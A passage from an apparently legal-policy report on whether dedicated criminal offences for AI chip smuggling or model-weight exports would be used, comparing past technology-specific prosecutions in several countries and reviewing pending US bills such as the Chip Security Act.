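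Use by some intermediaries can also count towards the limit, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Prosecutors would need evidence of what the operator knew about the company its customer was working for.

BIS has tried to make knowledge easier to prove. If a data centre won't or can't explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes the seller knows that the chips will be used for a restricted purpose, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. That presumption is useful in an administrative case but would be less useful in a criminal one. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not shift the burden of proving intent by telling jurors to presume it. Jurors could still infer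 knowledge from the seller's decision to go ahead, but they would also have to find that the seller knew the export was illegal.

Charges over rentals before 19 November 2026 would be harder still. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered some of these rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has urged companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS's earlier opinions suggested that such services were legal.

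BIS's guidance from May 2026 would also help the defence. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS said the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using their chips if their activities otherwise complied with the rules. An operator who read these documents and kept renting out chips would have a good case that it had not acted wilfully. BIS could still try to impose a fine.

A defendant could also argue that BIS had no power to make the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed more authority. Congress has not passed the bill. The argument seems weak for a seller who shipped chips, because ECRA plainly covers shipments. It is stronger for an operator who only signed up a new customer, because calling that a "transfer" stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

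### China's draft controls on models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

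If the model were on the list, the employee who copies closed weights to a foreign server would therefore need permission under the Chinese draft. An American employee usually doesn't need permission to do this. Neither country's rules would normally cover a foreign customer who only uses the model through an interface.

The United States and China may differ most on publication. In the United States, posting weights online takes them outside export controls. China's exemption covers technology that is already public, and its separate licensing process for open-source exports suggests that a developer might need approval before first releasing a listed model. If so, an unlicensed release could be an offence in China but not in the United States.

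The draft already affects companies, which must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's existing technology export regulations leave serious breaches to be prosecuted as general offences, such as smuggling, illegal business operations and leaking state secrets. It is unconfirmed whether the final version will change the penalties.

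## Have offences written for one technology been used?

Prosecutors have used most of the narrow technology offences that have a public record, but few of them often. South Korean courts issued 81 first-instance rulings under an industrial technology law between 2017 and 2021, and more than a third were acquittals. Taiwan's first case under its law on core technologies ended in prison terms of up to ten years. American prosecutors had brought a handful of chemical weapons cases by 2014, and appear never to have used an offence created in 2004 to cover smallpox.

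### Which offences to compare

The comparisons below cover separate crimes that a legislature created for a named weapon, technology or kind of secret. Each has been in force for at least two years, and courts, officials or researchers have published enough to show whether anyone has used it. The need for published evidence probably makes these offences seem to be used more often than they are, because little is published about offences that nobody charges.

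In 2004 the US Congress created offences covering portable anti-aircraft missiles, dirty bombs and the smallpox virus, all with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and their use has varied widely. Prosecutors have used the missile offence several times, including against the arms dealer Viktor Bout, whom a jury convicted in 2011. The first conviction for the dirty-bomb offence apparently came in 2015, when a jury found Glendon Crawford guilty of planning to build a radiation device to kill Muslims. There seem to have been no prosecutions for the smallpox offence.

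The wording of the offences does little to explain this. Only two laboratories in the world officially hold smallpox, so almost nobody could commit the crime. An offence may therefore go unused because the conduct it covers hardly ever happens, but chip smuggling is clearly not that rare.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to make it a crime to produce, hold or use chemical weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

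Most countries have done at least part of this. Around 2020, about 120 of the convention's 193 members had reported laws covering all the basic measures its inspectorate checks, while about 40 had reported none. By 2022, 185 UN members had sent at least one report on Resolution 1540. Neither system appears to publish a count of prosecutions, so the worldwide total is unknown.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that the government could identify only a handful of prosecutions under the American chemical weapons offence, which dates from 1998. Most involved terrorist plots or very dangerous substances. Carol Anne Bond had smeared irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The court held that the offence did not cover Bond's conduct, and the case suggests that prosecutors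 can be tempted to stretch a rarely used law.

British courts have jailed at least two people under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Ian Davison, a white supremacist who made the poison ricin, received ten years in 2010. Mohammed Ali received eight years in 2015 for trying to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent.

None of these defendants much resembles a chip smuggler. A trader who sells an ordinary industrial chemical to a forbidden customer is a closer parallel, but prosecutors have charged such traders with other crimes. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq an ingredient for mustard gas, was found guilty of complicity in war crimes. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of making false export declarations for shipments to Syria of isopropanol, a solvent that can also be used to make sarin.

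### Nuclear weapons and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that bought nuclear equipment for Pakistan and later sold such equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Its suppliers used front companies and misleading paperwork, as chip smugglers do. The table lists the main convictions of people who supplied Khan or the network.

| Defendant | Court and year | Main offence | Sentence |
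|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Bakr Siddiqui | Britain, 2001 | Illegal export | 12 months, suspended, and a fine |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands, 2005 | Unlicensed export of dual-use goods | 12 months, eight of them suspended, and fines |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa, 2007 | Breaches of nuclear and weapons-proliferation laws; forgery | 18 years, suspended, with three years of house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa, 2008 | Breaches of nuclear and weapons-proliferation laws | 13 years, suspended |
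| Gotthard Lerch | Germany, 2008 | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | Five and a half years |
| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | Breaches of the War Material Act, which bans helping anyone to make nuclear weapons | 50 months, 41 months and 24 months (the last suspended) |

Courts in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland used laws written for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, while British and Dutch prosecutors used ordinary export law. Sentences under the dedicated laws were longer when suspended time is included, but only three of the eight defendants received more than a year of unsuspended prison time.

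Secrecy hampered several of these cases. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over documents the defence had not received. The Swiss government shredded much of the Tinner evidence, which included weapon designs, and the family had reportedly worked for the CIA. A specialised offence does not address this problem, which could recur in a case about model weights if the evidence came from an intelligence agency.

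Some central figures never faced trial. Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004. Malaysia held his associate B. S. A. Tahir for about four years under a security law without charging him. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for the network while the country had no comprehensive export control law. Malaysia passed one, the Strategic Trade Act, in 2010 and now applies it to AI chips.

The case of Szuhsiung Ho is a better guide for model weights. Ho, an American engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state company with nuclear reactor technology, without the permission required by the Atomic Energy Act. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received two years in prison. Prosecutors called it the first US case under that provision, which had been law since the 1950s. The provision resembles a control on weights because it covers know-how as well as equipment and applies even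 when nobody has stolen anything.

### Economic espionage in the United States

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both offences charged against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer: ordinary trade secret theft (section 1832) and economic espionage (section 1831). Neither is limited to one technology, but comparing them shows how an extra element changes an offence. For economic espionage, that element is benefit to a foreign government or a body it controls.

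Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor, counted roughly 120 prosecutions under the act in its first 16 years, about ten of which used section 1831. That section was used in a larger share of the act's cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and was set up to find Chinese government spying. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao (2021), writing in MIT Technology Review, found 77 cases in the programme. Nineteen involved charges under the act, and eight of those included economic espionage under section 1831.

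Internal rules may explain some of the gap. Prosecutors need approval from senior officials in Washington to charge economic espionage, but since 2001 they have generally not needed it to charge trade secret theft.

Prosecutors have also failed to prove the extra element at trial. Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, was stopped at a Chicago airport in 2007 with more than a thousand company documents and a one-way ticket to China. The judge found her guilty of trade secret theft but not of economic espionage, and sentenced her to four years in prison. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker accused of taking memory-chip designs from the American company Micron, was acquitted in 2024. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, had earlier pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and paid $60 million after prosecutors dropped the espionage charges. In the Ding case, the court set aside the espionage verdicts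 but left the theft verdicts in place.

Prosecutors have won convictions on the espionage charge when they had direct evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who had corresponded with Chinese officials for years, was sentenced to nearly 16 years in prison in 2010. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom American agents lured to Belgium, was sentenced to 20 years.

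Heavy use of an offence can also harm innocent people. Andrew Kim (2018) studied a sample of 187 people charged under the act between 1997 and 2015. About a fifth of the defendants of Asian heritage were never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants.

Economic espionage closely matches the theft of model weights, since both would involve the same kind of evidence and victim. It doesn't fit chip smuggling well, because smugglers normally buy chips rather than steal them.

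### South Korea's industrial technology law

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act, passed in 2006, covers technologies that the government has designated. It reserves the heaviest penalties for leaking "national core technologies" abroad. Prosecutors often charge violations of the Act together with trade secret theft and breach of trust. They did so against seven defendants in a case about camera-testing equipment, which the Supreme Court of Korea (2026, judgment 2025도11906) sent back for a new appeal hearing.

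Many South Korean statistics cover "technology-leak crimes" in general, which makes the act look more successful than it is. The table compares figures for the act alone, from Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Technology Crime Acquittal Rate at 35%*, with Justice Ministry figures for the wider group, from *산업기술 유출자 60.1%가 무죄·집행유예* by 권, 박 and 박. A few rulings had other outcomes.

| First-instance rulings | Industrial technology act, 2017–2021 | All technology-leak crimes, 2025 |
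|---|---|---|
| Number | 81 | 143 |
| Acquitted | 34.6% | 9.1% |
| Suspended prison sentence | 39.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Prison | 6.2% | 18.9% |

The difference in dates explains some of the gap in acquittals. Courts acquitted in about 28 per cent of the wider group in 2021, and the acquittal rate has fallen steeply since. South Korean newspapers often add acquittals to suspended sentences and report that 60 per cent of offenders went free. That combined share has barely changed since 2021, so it does not show that prosecutors now win far more often and judges suspend more of the sentences.

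The act still seems unusually hard to use. Over a recent five-year period, courts acquitted in 29.8 per cent of cases under it, compared with 3.1 per cent of all criminal cases, according to a Judicial Policy Research Institute study that 권 and 박 describe in *일반 형사사건과 동일 취급…전담 재판부 신설해야*. In 2023, 40.6 per cent of first-instance cases under the act took more than two years, compared with 15.4 per cent under the trade secret law and less than 4 per cent for crime generally.

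Prosecutors charged only 18.7 per cent of technology-leak cases over five years and closed about a quarter for reasons such as insufficient evidence (박 and 박, *기술유출 사건 5건 중 4건은 ‘기소조차 안했다’*). In 2025 they handled 533 cases involving 1,189 people, a five-year high that 최 (2026), in *기술유출범죄 5년새 최대…실형 27명 ‘솜방망이’*, contrasted with the 27 prison sentences. These figures cannot be used to calculate an imprisonment rate, because many of the people sentenced in 2025 had been charged earlier.

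One reason for the acquittals is how courts read the official list. An engineer took files on ultra-pure water, which chip factories use for cleaning, to a Chinese consulting firm. Financial News reported that the trial and appeal courts imposed three years in prison for leaking trade secrets and breach of trust, but acquitted the engineer under the technology act. The courts read the relevant entry, "fresh water", as covering only seawater treatment, so evidence that was sufficient for two general offences did not prove the additional element the act requires.

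A case can also fail because the owner was careless. A retired shipbuilding engineer downloaded 52 confidential documents about gas tankers and earned 1 billion won advising two Chinese shipyards. In 2023 a court acquitted him, partly because his secrecy pledge had not named the technology and the company had not used safeguards such as passwords (박, *中에 LNG선 기술 빼돌려도 무죄…도둑보다 집주인 단속 소홀 문제시*). Judges may now be less strict about owners' safeguards. In December 2026 the Supreme Court held that files most employees could open on an internal network might still be trade secrets (김주희, 2026, *반도체 영업자료 중국 경쟁사에 유출*). That question would matter a great deal to AI companies whose staff have wide access to model weights.

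South Korea has also made the act easier to use. Since July 2025, prosecutors have had to prove only that the leaker knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was the leaker's purpose. The maximum fine for leaking national core technology rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). It is too early to tell whether these changes will reduce acquittals. Some sentences are already substantial. In July 2026, a Seoul court sentenced two former LG Display employees to five years and two years in prison for passing technology to a Chinese competitor, according to 윤's *'中에 기술 유출' LG디스플레이 직원들 1심서 실형* (2026).

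### Taiwan and the TSMC secrets

In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to punish the theft of trade secrets in "national core key technologies". Taipei Times reported that the new penalties took effect in December 2023, when the government's list had 22 technologies. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations* explains that prosecutors can prove the foreign element by showing either that the thief acted for a foreign government, a hostile force or a body under its control, or that the thief intended the technology for use abroad. The law also covers attempts and can make an employer liable for an employee's crime.

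The first case concerned TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. He wanted TSMC to buy more of Tokyo Electron's etching machines. Between 2023 and 2025, he asked former colleagues for confidential data on how etching machines performed in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced, and photographed the files.

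TSMC noticed unusual access to its files and complained to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Searches began 17 days later, and prosecutors indicted the first three defendants in August under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. In December they charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft, but the Taipei Times noted that prosecutors had not accused the subsidiary of using the data. The court gave its verdicts in April 2026.

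| Defendant | Sought in the 2025 indictments | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC engineer | Charged in January 2026 | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC engineer | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC engineer | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | Charged in January 2026 | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million, for destroying evidence |
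| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$120 million fine | NT$150 million fine, suspended if it paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state |

The figures sought come from *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, when Lu's appeal was still pending (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). Tokyo Electron's subsidiary chose not to appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

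TSMC's attitude affected the sentences as well as the investigation. Bruyas (2026) explained in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that Wu and Ko confessed and obtained written forgiveness from the company, whereas Chen Wei-chieh did neither in full. According to a detention order by the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying secrets and sending them to Chen Li-ming but denied the national security offence. The order also shows that prosecutors relied on intended use abroad, so they did not have to tie anyone to a foreign government, as American prosecutors must under section 1831.

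The law was also first used against different targets from the ones its supporters intended. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章忠信, 2026) points out that Taiwan wrote its trade secret laws with China in mind, but the two prominent TSMC disputes of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor.

In July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, for allegedly copying 21 documents to impress investors in a planned Chinese company. TSMC recovered the copies before any technology was transferred, according to *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026). Prosecutors are seeking a seven-year prison sentence.

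Taiwan's law is the best match for model weights among these comparisons, if the weights are a trade secret and the government has listed them. It doesn't fit chips, and prosecutors could not use it in the August 2026 server case.

### What separates used offences from unused ones

These comparisons are too few, and too different, to measure the effect of any one factor. They do suggest which ones matter.

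| Offence | Who usually raises the alarm | Extra element | Easier charge for the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Police, often through undercover work | A prohibited chemical or purpose | Export or customs offences, for suppliers |
| Nuclear weapons | Intelligence agencies | A link to nuclear weapons or technology | Unlicensed export |
| US economic espionage | The employer | Benefit to a foreign government | Trade secret theft |
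| South Korean industrial technology | The employer | A place on the official list | Trade secret theft, breach of trust |
| Taiwanese core technology | The employer | A place on the official list, and a foreign link | Trade secret theft |

A complaining victim seems to matter most. TSMC had monitoring systems, knew which files were secret and wanted its former engineers punished, so it could give prosecutors much of their case at the start. The Khan network had no such victim, since the manufacturers had been paid. A company whose weights are stolen would be in TSMC's position, but one that sells its weights illegally would have strong reason to keep quiet. A chip manufacturer is in between, since it may have been deceived but has still made the sale.

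How much an extra element discourages charges depends on how hard it is to prove. Taiwanese prosecutors could get a letter from the economics ministry confirming that a process was on the list. Proving what an engineer knew about a foreign government's interests is much harder, and *Jin* and the Ding case both failed on that point. But a list helps prosecutors only if its entries are clear, as the ultra-pure water case shows.

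Specialists help at every stage of a case. Taiwan has a prosecutors' branch and a court dedicated to intellectual property, and the main TSMC defendants' convictions became final about a year after the complaint. South Korea has specialist police units, but ordinary judges hear the cases in most places, and only the Seoul Central District Court has its own technical examiners. A final ruling in South Korea usually takes four or five years. The vice-president of one SK Hynix supplier began leaking chipmaking methods in 2018 and received a final sentence of only 18 months in June 2025.

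Prosecutors may still use the dedicated offence when an easier charge is available, because they can bring both. They routinely do so in Taiwan and South Korea, where the general charge can still lead to a conviction if the dedicated one fails. But the dedicated offence adds less when the easier charge can lead to prison on its own. Jin went to prison for four years without an espionage conviction, and the South Korean engineer received three years without a conviction under the technology act.

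## Would new offences for AI chips or model weights be used?

A new US offence of smuggling AI chips would probably appear in many indictments but produce few extra convictions, because prosecutors can already charge nearly all the same conduct. Prosecutors in Taiwan would have more use for one, since exporting the chips to China is not yet a crime there. Existing law leaves a wider gap for model weights, but charges would be rare because few companies own weights worth controlling, and a company that sells its own weights illegally is unlikely to report itself.

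### The proposals in December 2026

The measures most likely to become law are in the annual US defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, but Congress had not yet passed the final package. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had commented on the three bills but not endorsed them.

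| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly adds | Conduct that would become criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Duties to track or audit chips abroad | Wilfully exporting a chip without the required safeguard, even to a friendly country |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Limits on which licences officials can grant | Very little, since these sales already need a licence |
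| MATCH Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Wider controls on chipmaking equipment | Probably, wilfully selling or servicing newly restricted machines without permission |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Rewards and protection for informants | No new export crime |
| ECRA Penalty Increase Act | Introduced in the House in November 2025 | Higher civil fines | None |
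| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Power to license remote use of chips | Wilfully providing access without a required licence |
| Senator Hawley's bill on AI and China | Introduced in January 2025 | A ban on most AI trade and research with China | Sending model weights to almost anyone in China, among much else |
| Draft international agreements | Published by researchers and campaigners | Duties on governments | Whatever each country then chose to criminalise |

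Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress meets, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Duties to track chips

The Chip Security Act comes closest to creating a new chip offence. Under the version in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department "shall require any covered integrated circuit product that is exported" to have a "chip security mechanism". This could be software that reports the chip's location, regular audits, or a written assurance from a reliable American operator. A breach "shall be deemed a violation of the Export Control Reform Act", so under the existing penalties a careless exporter could be fined and a wilful one imprisoned for up to 20 years.

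An American company can now send an H200 server to Britain without a licence. Under the act, it would commit a crime if it wilfully sent the server without the required safeguard, or wilfully refused to give the department information for its planned record of where chips are and who uses them. These offences would mostly affect ordinary exporters, and BIS would probably deal with most breaches through fines.

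The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The June text gives the department a year after enactment to issue its final rule, so charges are unlikely before 2028.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is mainly about which exports officials may approve. Under the version introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), BIS "shall require a license for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of AI chips to companies based in China and other countries of concern. BIS already requires those licences. The bill has no penalty clause because it would become part of ECRA, which already has one. According to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the later version in the Senate defence bill would ban exports of the most advanced chips to those countries for 18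 months.

The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, would have American officials negotiate with allies before imposing US controls on foreign suppliers. Under the latest version, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, Eastland reports. If the government imposed that requirement under ECRA, a company that wilfully ignored it could face charges.

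### Rewards and higher fines

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations. It passed the Senate unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected and could sue an employer that punished them, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (PolicyRisk). The bill copies a programme at the US securities regulator that has helped bring in more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a briefing from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill.

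An employee whose tip led to a fine like Applied Materials' $252.5 million could earn $25 million to $76 million. If rewards come only from fines, reporting a small smuggler would pay much less, because courts usually fine individual defendants little or nothing. The scheme therefore gives people at large companies a strong reason to report violations, but offers little to a warehouse worker who sees someone relabelling crates.

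BIS asked Congress in February 2026 to consider higher fines but did not propose a figure. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise the maximum civil fine from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation, or from twice to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Rep. Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). Under those limits, Applied Materials could have faced a fine of about $505 million. With maximum fines, a company that makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales would lose money on average if its chance of being caught were above 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent now.

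The head of BIS enforcement has also supported a longer time limit for bringing export cases, according to Torres Trade Law. A longer limit may help prosecutors more than a new crime would, because diversion can stay hidden for longer than the five years they have under ECRA.

### Hawley's bill and the draft treaties

Senator Josh Hawley's bill is the only one in the table that would generally make it a crime to send model weights to China. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would ban the export of AI "technology or intellectual property to or within the People's Republic of China", including anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face ECRA's criminal penalties.

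The bill would also ban imports. Someone who knowingly downloaded a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could face up to 20 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. A separate offence would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies. It would carry fines of up to $1 million for a person and $100 million for an organisation, but no prison term. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would damage American research. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee in January 2025, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

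Several draft agreements would involve other governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording its owners from manufacture to destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also calls for chip tracking and coordinated controls. *Article VI* of a third draft, published by the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, would let members sell AI chips to one another but not to countries outside the treaty.

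These drafts place duties on governments, so a smuggler would commit a crime only after a country had passed its own law. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence, but leaves open whether members would use prison sentences, fines or licensing. The commentary to Article IX suggests that members might expand the concept of crimes against humanity. The prohibitions in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which draws partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, extend to transfer and possession. The convention's record is a reason for caution, since more than two decades after it took effect, dozens of its members had reported none of the basic laws it requires.

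### Conduct that US law may miss

| Conduct | Can US prosecutors charge it now? | Would a proposal change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing a smuggled chip | Yes, if the owner bought, stored or used it knowing that someone had exported it illegally | No |
| Disabling a location check | Only as part of another offence, such as hiding a diversion | Perhaps, under the Chip Security Act |
| Failing to report a missing chip | Usually no, unless a licence or an earlier statement created a duty | Perhaps, under the Chip Security Act |
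| Selling a chip recklessly | No, but BIS can fine the seller | No |
| Diverting a chip between foreign countries | Yes, if US controls cover the chip and the person acted wilfully | Not for chips |
| Selling your own closed weights to an unlisted Chinese company | Usually no | Yes, under Hawley's bill |

A possession offence would be easy to prove if the law required every owner to register. But many of the smuggled chips are in China, where American police can't seize them, and a register would burden every honest owner elsewhere. Such a law would be more useful in Malaysia or Singapore, where local police could enter a warehouse and compare serial numbers with the register.

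A customer who switches off a chip's location software today may be breaking a contract but usually isn't committing a crime. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show American auditors where their chips are. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not ban tampering. It would have the Commerce Department study how to prevent tampering and what that would cost on a large scale, and companies might have to report tampering. The Commerce Department would probably have to write an explicit ban into its rule to make tampering an offence in itself.

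Under the same text, the rule "may include a reporting requirement". The earlier version in Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) required licence holders to "promptly report" credible information about a diverted chip. A firm duty to report would help prosecutors, who could use a company's own emails to prove that it failed to report, without tracing the chip to China. But it could discourage companies from looking for missing chips, unless they also had to carry out regular checks.

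Congress deliberately left reckless sales outside the criminal law by requiring wilfulness for a conviction. A recklessness offence would cover the salesman who ignored the fact that his buyer was a three-month-old company with no data centre. It would also expose many honest sales staff to prosecution over warning signs that look obvious only in hindsight. BIS can already fine their employer, but according to Lawfare, it is reluctant to do so without evidence of knowledge.

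A new American offence could add most against diversion outside the United States. The smuggling statute does not cover such shipments, so prosecutors have to use ECRA and prove that the foreign reseller knew the sale was unlawful. An offence of knowingly re-exporting an AI chip to a forbidden buyer would be easier to prove, but none of these proposals contains one.

### What dedicated offences could improve

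Supporters can argue that a law written for AI chips would give clearer notice of what is forbidden. That would make little difference to someone who uses fake labels and a front company, because hiding the export already suggests they knew it was illegal. It would matter more for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, because their operators could argue that BIS's new rule exceeds its powers. The Remote Access Security Act would weaken that argument by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

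A dedicated offence could also be easier to prove, but only if Congress removed a hard-to-prove element or replaced it with an easier one. The three bills in the defence package rely on ECRA and still require proof of wilfulness. Adding an element, such as an intention to help the Chinese army, would make convictions harder to obtain, as the failed economic espionage charges show.

The strongest argument for new offences concerns countries that the chips pass through. Prosecutors in Singapore have to show that someone lied, and those in Taiwan have to show that someone forged a document or betrayed an employer. If exporting the chips without a permit were itself a crime, they could also charge people who sold them openly. Such an offence would also help to satisfy the dual criminality rule in extradition cases. The other country would have to create the offence, because a new American law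 would not change the Singaporean laws that a judge there compares the conduct with.

### Why new crimes might change little

The only confirmed sentence in an AI chip case was a year and a day, far below the current maximum. Raising the maximum would have little effect if sentences stay that low. Congress could do more by directing the Sentencing Commission to use the higher starting level for AI chips. That would add about three years to the usual range for a first offender who pleads guilty.

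The main constraint on using new offences is detecting violations. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reported a violation to the American authorities only after TechInsights, a research company, found that a Huawei chip appeared to have been made by TSMC. By then TSMC had shipped millions of chips to China, according to Lawfare. A new offence would not have uncovered those sales sooner.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act accept this point. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that BIS can't keep up with diversion unless technology helps companies spot and report it. How well that would work depends on the method. One kind of location check times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a genuine chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. A slow answer proves much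 less, because the network may be busy. The check is therefore better at confirming that a chip is in the right place than at proving it has gone to China.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that users can easily fake some other kinds of location data, and that BIS might struggle to interpret even accurate data. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. Prosecutors in the New York server case allege that the defendants prepared for inspections by using thousands of replicas. Location checks and inspections are still likely to produce more leads than a new offence would, but investigators would have to turn those leads into evidence.

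Enforcement takes staff. The Commerce Department told Congress that its enforcement arm had $87 million in funding for fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties. About nine tenths of the penalties came from Cadence, so the figures don't show that each extra agent would bring in enough to cover their cost. The 2027 budget request includes 38 engineers who could decide whether items need a licence and testify in criminal trials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Those engineers would be useful whichever offence prosecutors charged.

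Technical definitions also become outdated. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would write the score of 4,800 into the statute, although Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already scores about 5,300. The bill avoids restricting such cards by covering only chips "designed or marketed for use in a data center", but lawyers could then dispute how a chip was marketed. The bill would also prevent BIS from changing the figures until two years after the government sends Congress a strategy on AI.

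Policy on particular chips changes even faster. Officials loosened the rules on H200 sales to China in January 2026, but the April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel existing licences and refuse new ones until after the strategy appears. A crime that named the H200 would have had to be amended repeatedly, whereas the ECRA offence adjusts automatically when the licensing rules change.

Restrictions can also push customers towards foreign suppliers. A former congressman who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the law encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. His argument is against strict controls in general, but criminal penalties for tracking failures would give customers another reason to choose foreign suppliers.

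### The Ohkawara Kakohki case

A Japanese case shows the risk that investigators will misread a technical rule. Ohkawara Kakohki, a company in Yokohama, makes spray dryers, which turn a mist of liquid into powder. Japan restricts exports of some dryers because they could be used to make biological weapons. The dispute was over whether the company's dryers could be sterilised in the way the rule described. Police reasoned that they could, because heating an empty machine would kill some bacteria.

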